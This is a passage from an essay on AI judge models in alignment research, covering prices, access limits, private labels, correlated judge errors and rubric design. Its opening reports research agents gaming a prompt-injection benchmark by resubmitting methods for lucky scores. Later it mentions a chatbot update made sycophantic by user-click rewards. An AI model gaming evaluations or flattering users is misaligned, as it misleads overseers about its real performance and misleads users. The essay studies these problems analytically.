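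But someone still has to choose what the agents try to improve. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another. An inexperienced group could easily have reported the 71% as a success. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

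Many alignment problems have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that agents' research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, because much of alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Cheap agents would increase the demand for experienced reviewers, since there would be many more results to examine.

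### Counting who does the research

The budgets, grants and experiments above show that some experiments have become affordable, but they don't measure how many groups now do alignment research or what share of the influential work comes from the largest groups. A careful count of authors' affiliations over time could show whether more institutions are publishing.

Chen and colleagues' paper, for example, could be counted as Anthropic's or as the work of three institutions. Its first author was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and gives a New York University email address, the second was at the University of California, Berkeley, and the third was at Anthropic. Affiliations also do not show who funded the work. A university team with an Alignment Project grant would count as independent, although OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the fund's supporters.

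Influence has to be measured differently, such as by the share of citations that goes to the five most cited organisations, or the share of methods in widely used models that those organisations developed. Free tools can increase both access to research and the concentration of influence. For example, a new group that uses Petri to run its first study adds to the number of institutions doing alignment research and also to Anthropic's citations.

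Grants, better open-weight models and growing interest in AI could also increase the number of institutions doing alignment research, so even a clear rise would not show that judge models caused it. A fairer test would compare topics that need many labels, such as sycophancy, with topics that need few, such as alignment theory. If cheap judging matters, the number of institutions should have grown faster in the topics that need many labels, especially among groups with little money.

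## Who controls the judges that others rely on?

A few companies own the strongest models, so they decide who can use them as judges and what others may do with the results. Open-weight judges make others much less dependent on these companies. But outsiders still cannot see the labels that companies keep private, and these judges may make the same mistakes as the models they replace.

### Access to the strongest models

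In September 2026 the strongest new models went to selected customers first. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first.

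Both restrictions were short. Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, two weeks after announcing it. OpenAI now sells Astra to any developer, and *GPT-6 Astra* lists the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With the 1,500-token input and 200-token verdict assumed earlier, each verdict costs 2.5 cents, or $125 for 5,000 replies. Teams that can wait for results pay half as much.

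Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, and called this a temporary step. A research group outside the United States therefore risks losing access partway through a long study if it relies on an American company's newest model.

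Outsiders cannot use some models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic already uses an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

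It is unclear whether either company uses its unreleased models as judges. But OpenAI says other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Developers can therefore train models using judges that no outsider can test.

Even when a company sells access to a model, customers may only be able to send it prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) compared the access that seven companies gave safety researchers. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for Astra. Outsiders also cannot train a probe on the activations of a model whose weights are secret, although probes were the most accurate repair in Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparison.

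### Schemes for researchers

OpenAI gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on any publicly available model, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The company is especially interested in applicants with limited financial and institutional resources. $1,000 buys 40,000 Astra verdicts at 2.5 cents each, enough to label the replies in the sycophancy example eight times.

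In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger scheme that will give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT. The company writes in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that frontier AI should benefit more than "a few companies and well-resourced labs". The scheme starts with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). ChatGPT can help a researcher write a rubric, but API credits are more useful for collecting thousands of verdicts.

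Four organisations are getting much deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will share internal resources with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these can include source code, unfinished models, and training and evaluation data. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, so it may be able to find faults in the company's judges that nobody could find without internal access.

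This access still depends on OpenAI, which chose the organisations and signed an agreement with each. OpenAI plans to work with more organisations, but a university group with a competing theory of sycophancy cannot simply download the same data.

### What companies let others train

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have restricted the use of their models for developing competing ones. Their terms in 2025 did not prohibit a team from using one of these models as a judge to measure how often a chatbot flatters, but training a model on the judge's verdicts could breach them.

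A small classifier that only detects flattery is unlikely to compete with a general-purpose chatbot, but a chatbot trained on the judge's preference labels might, even if a university built it for research. A reward model falls in between, because its purpose is to train other models.

OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute them. A team could therefore train a sycophancy classifier for its own use, but if it published the classifier, it would lose the exception and have to argue that the classifier did not compete with OpenAI's products. The rule is awkward for research because a published judge saves other groups from having to develop their own.

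Companies also have a growing reason to watch for users who collect many outputs. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distil its models, or train other models to copy them. A university that collects 100,000 scored replies to train a judge could look much the same to the company.

Restrictive terms have not stopped researchers from publishing such judges. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's scores in 2023, and Salinas and colleagues could still test it two years later. A team that wants to avoid the question can collect its training labels from an open-weight model whose licence allows this, or ask the company for written permission.

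### Weaker judges and newer models

Judge models available to outside researchers reduce the need for human labels least when evaluating the newest models, because a judge that is no more accurate than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of labels needed. A developer with a stronger unreleased model may be able to reduce that number further by using it as the judge.

Suppose measuring a newly released chatbot would take 1,000 expert labels at $39 each, or $39,000. A university whose judge makes at least as many mistakes as the chatbot would need about 500 labels, costing $19,500. The developer might need as few as 125 labels, costing about $4,900, if its judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the chatbot.

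These are the best cases, and Dorner and colleagues often found smaller savings. The developer also loses its advantage when it measures its strongest model, because it has no better model to use as the judge. Accuracy on the task matters more than general ability, so a small judge that a university has carefully trained to recognise flattery could beat a much larger one. Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage when they test a new model for faults that only a very capable judge can recognise.

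### Private labels

A company that runs a popular service can collect human labels as a by-product. Arena, which runs the successor to Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to compare websites built by two anonymous models. Chi and colleagues, several of whom work there, trained their reward model on 20,160 of these votes and kept them private. They released 6,390 of the 6,858 comparisons they used for testing and withheld the rest because of internal filtering policies.

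Outsiders can therefore test their own judges on most of the same comparisons, but they cannot retrain the reward model on the original votes or check whether its errors come from those votes. They could train on the released comparisons instead, though they would have less than a third as much data and would need a different test set.

Private user feedback is harder to check. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in 2025 used clicks from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. Outsiders could see that the chatbot had become more flattering, but they could not examine the clicks to learn how much flattery users had rewarded. Public information about that signal comes mainly from OpenAI's account.

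Private labels have limited value because they sometimes improve accuracy only slightly, and they don't stay useful. Chi and colleagues' reward model was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best prompted judge. Lin and colleagues trained their judge without human labels partly because annotations become obsolete as models improve.

Their judge has only 11 billion parameters. On general requests about images it did slightly better than much larger models, but on safety it did far worse:

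| Judge | General requests | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without human labels, 11 billion parameters | 50% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 69% |

The two columns come from different tests, so figures can be compared only within a column. On the safety pairs, the small judge scored below the 50% or so expected from random guessing, both before and after training. Private labels may therefore matter most for safety, where alignment researchers most need to check a company's work.

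### When judges make the same mistakes

If most groups use the same few judges, their results will agree even when they are wrong. For example, the invented judge flags 18% of replies as flattering when the true share is 10%. If ten teams each used it on 500 new replies, their combined estimate would be about 18%, with a standard error of only 0.5 percentage points, so the ten studies would look like strong confirmation of a figure that is 8 points too high.

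Switching to another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Two good models often give the same answer simply because both are right. For multiple-choice questions with m options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is:

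a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option on about 65 questions. If they choose the same option on 78, CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. A value of 0 means they agree no more than equally accurate models with unrelated mistakes would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided are not treated as completely disagreeing.

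Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine open-weight judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges saw neither the answer options nor an answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers measured similarity separately, on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

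The Qwen models come from one developer, but the pattern also held between models from different developers. Excluding models from the judge's own company, as many studies do, therefore removes only part of the bias.

The researchers also tested 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. On both MMLU-Pro and another set of hard questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

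If the trend continues, better judges would make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes would be common to all of them. Shared mistakes also weaken panels, in which several judges vote. The table covers three hypothetical judges, each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

| Overlap between the judges' mistakes | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2.8% |
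| Half of each judge's mistakes are common to all three | 5.8% |
| All mistakes are common | 10% |

If the judges share half of their mistakes, the panel still helps, but its error rate is about twice what a team would expect from independent judges. If they share all of their mistakes, the team pays three times as much as it would for one judge and gains nothing.

Similar models may also be less useful for training one another. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models.

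All of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. Two judges may differ more about whether a reply is flattering than about a fact in chemistry, or they may have learned the same preferences from similar training data. The results also show only a correlation between similarity and scores. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

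It is also unclear how concentrated the use of judges is. Many of the studies above used OpenAI's models as judges, including HealthBench and Cheng and colleagues' work on sycophancy. More recently, Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3, Arnal and colleagues DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Banerjee and colleagues a Qwen model. These choices add variety, though perhaps less than the number of companies suggests.

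Teams can reduce shared errors before they start. The simplest form of CAPA needs only two models' answers to the same questions, so a team can easily choose panel members that make different mistakes. A team trying to confirm an earlier result can also use a different judge from the original study and check a sample against its own human labels. In the example of the ten teams, even 100 human labels per team would give 1,000 in total, enough to reveal an 8-point error.

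Repeating a study with exactly the same judge is also useful because it shows whether the original team made a mistake elsewhere, but the company that provides the judge can make this impossible. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team whose software still requested the old model would have received verdicts from the new one.

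### Who writes the rubric

Whoever writes a widely used rubric decides which behaviour counts as a fault. A chatbot that praises someone for leaving rubbish in a park passes a sycophancy rubric that covers only agreement with false statements, but fails under Cheng and colleagues' broader definition. A developer that trains against the narrower rubric could report steady progress while its chatbot kept flattering people who asked for advice.

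Small choices in a rubric or testing tool can spread in the same way. In Anthropic's Bloom, a conversation counts towards the main result if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10. Groups that want to compare their results with published ones have a reason to keep that threshold, even if another would suit their question better.

Companies also advise others on how to test their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways for outside organisations to design evaluations, and the company hopes the playbook will inform emerging standards. OpenAI has practical experience that most outsiders lack, so some of this advice is probably useful. But OpenAI would benefit from standards that overlooked its models' faults, so the people who set standards should not rely mainly on advice from the companies whose models the standards cover.

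Rubrics are easier to challenge than most other forms of influence, because anyone can read and rewrite a published one. Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench's criteria for Japan, and other researchers compared criteria from a later version with clinical guidelines. A team that disagrees with a definition of flattery could use a judge model to rejudge 5,000 replies under its own definition for about $63 at the earlier price. Asking crowd workers to relabel them would cost about $10,000, not counting set-up. Either way, the team needs the original replies, so researchers who publish only scores make their rubrics much harder to challenge.

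### Open-weight judges and the older inequality

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that a few companies will control judging. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the frontier. That is a small disadvantage for most studies. Kimi K3, for example, agreed with Kochelka and colleagues' labels almost as closely as Claude Opus 5 did.

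Once a team has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it away, and the team can fine-tune it, train probes on it and give other groups the exact version it used. But if companies keep more of their best models private, open-weight models could lag much more than four months behind the models that developers use internally.

The supply of new open-weight models depends on companies too. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, could keep their next models private. Researchers would still have the old ones, but those would gradually become too weak to judge new chatbots.

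University researchers have also published tools, such as Stanford's AlpacaFarm, but these can still depend indirectly on a company. AlpacaFarm relied on OpenAI's models, and JudgeLM, which was trained on GPT-4's scores, probably learned some of GPT-4's mistakes. A published judge is more independent if its developers trained it on human labels or on labels from several dissimilar models.

Human annotation also favoured rich organisations. In the earlier example, having doctors label 5,000 replies cost $213,000, far more than most university projects can afford. Large AI companies could pay for such labels, keep them private and write the guidelines themselves. HealthBench took 262 physicians to develop, but a small group can now read and question the physicians' criteria, and apply them with a judge it runs on rented hardware.
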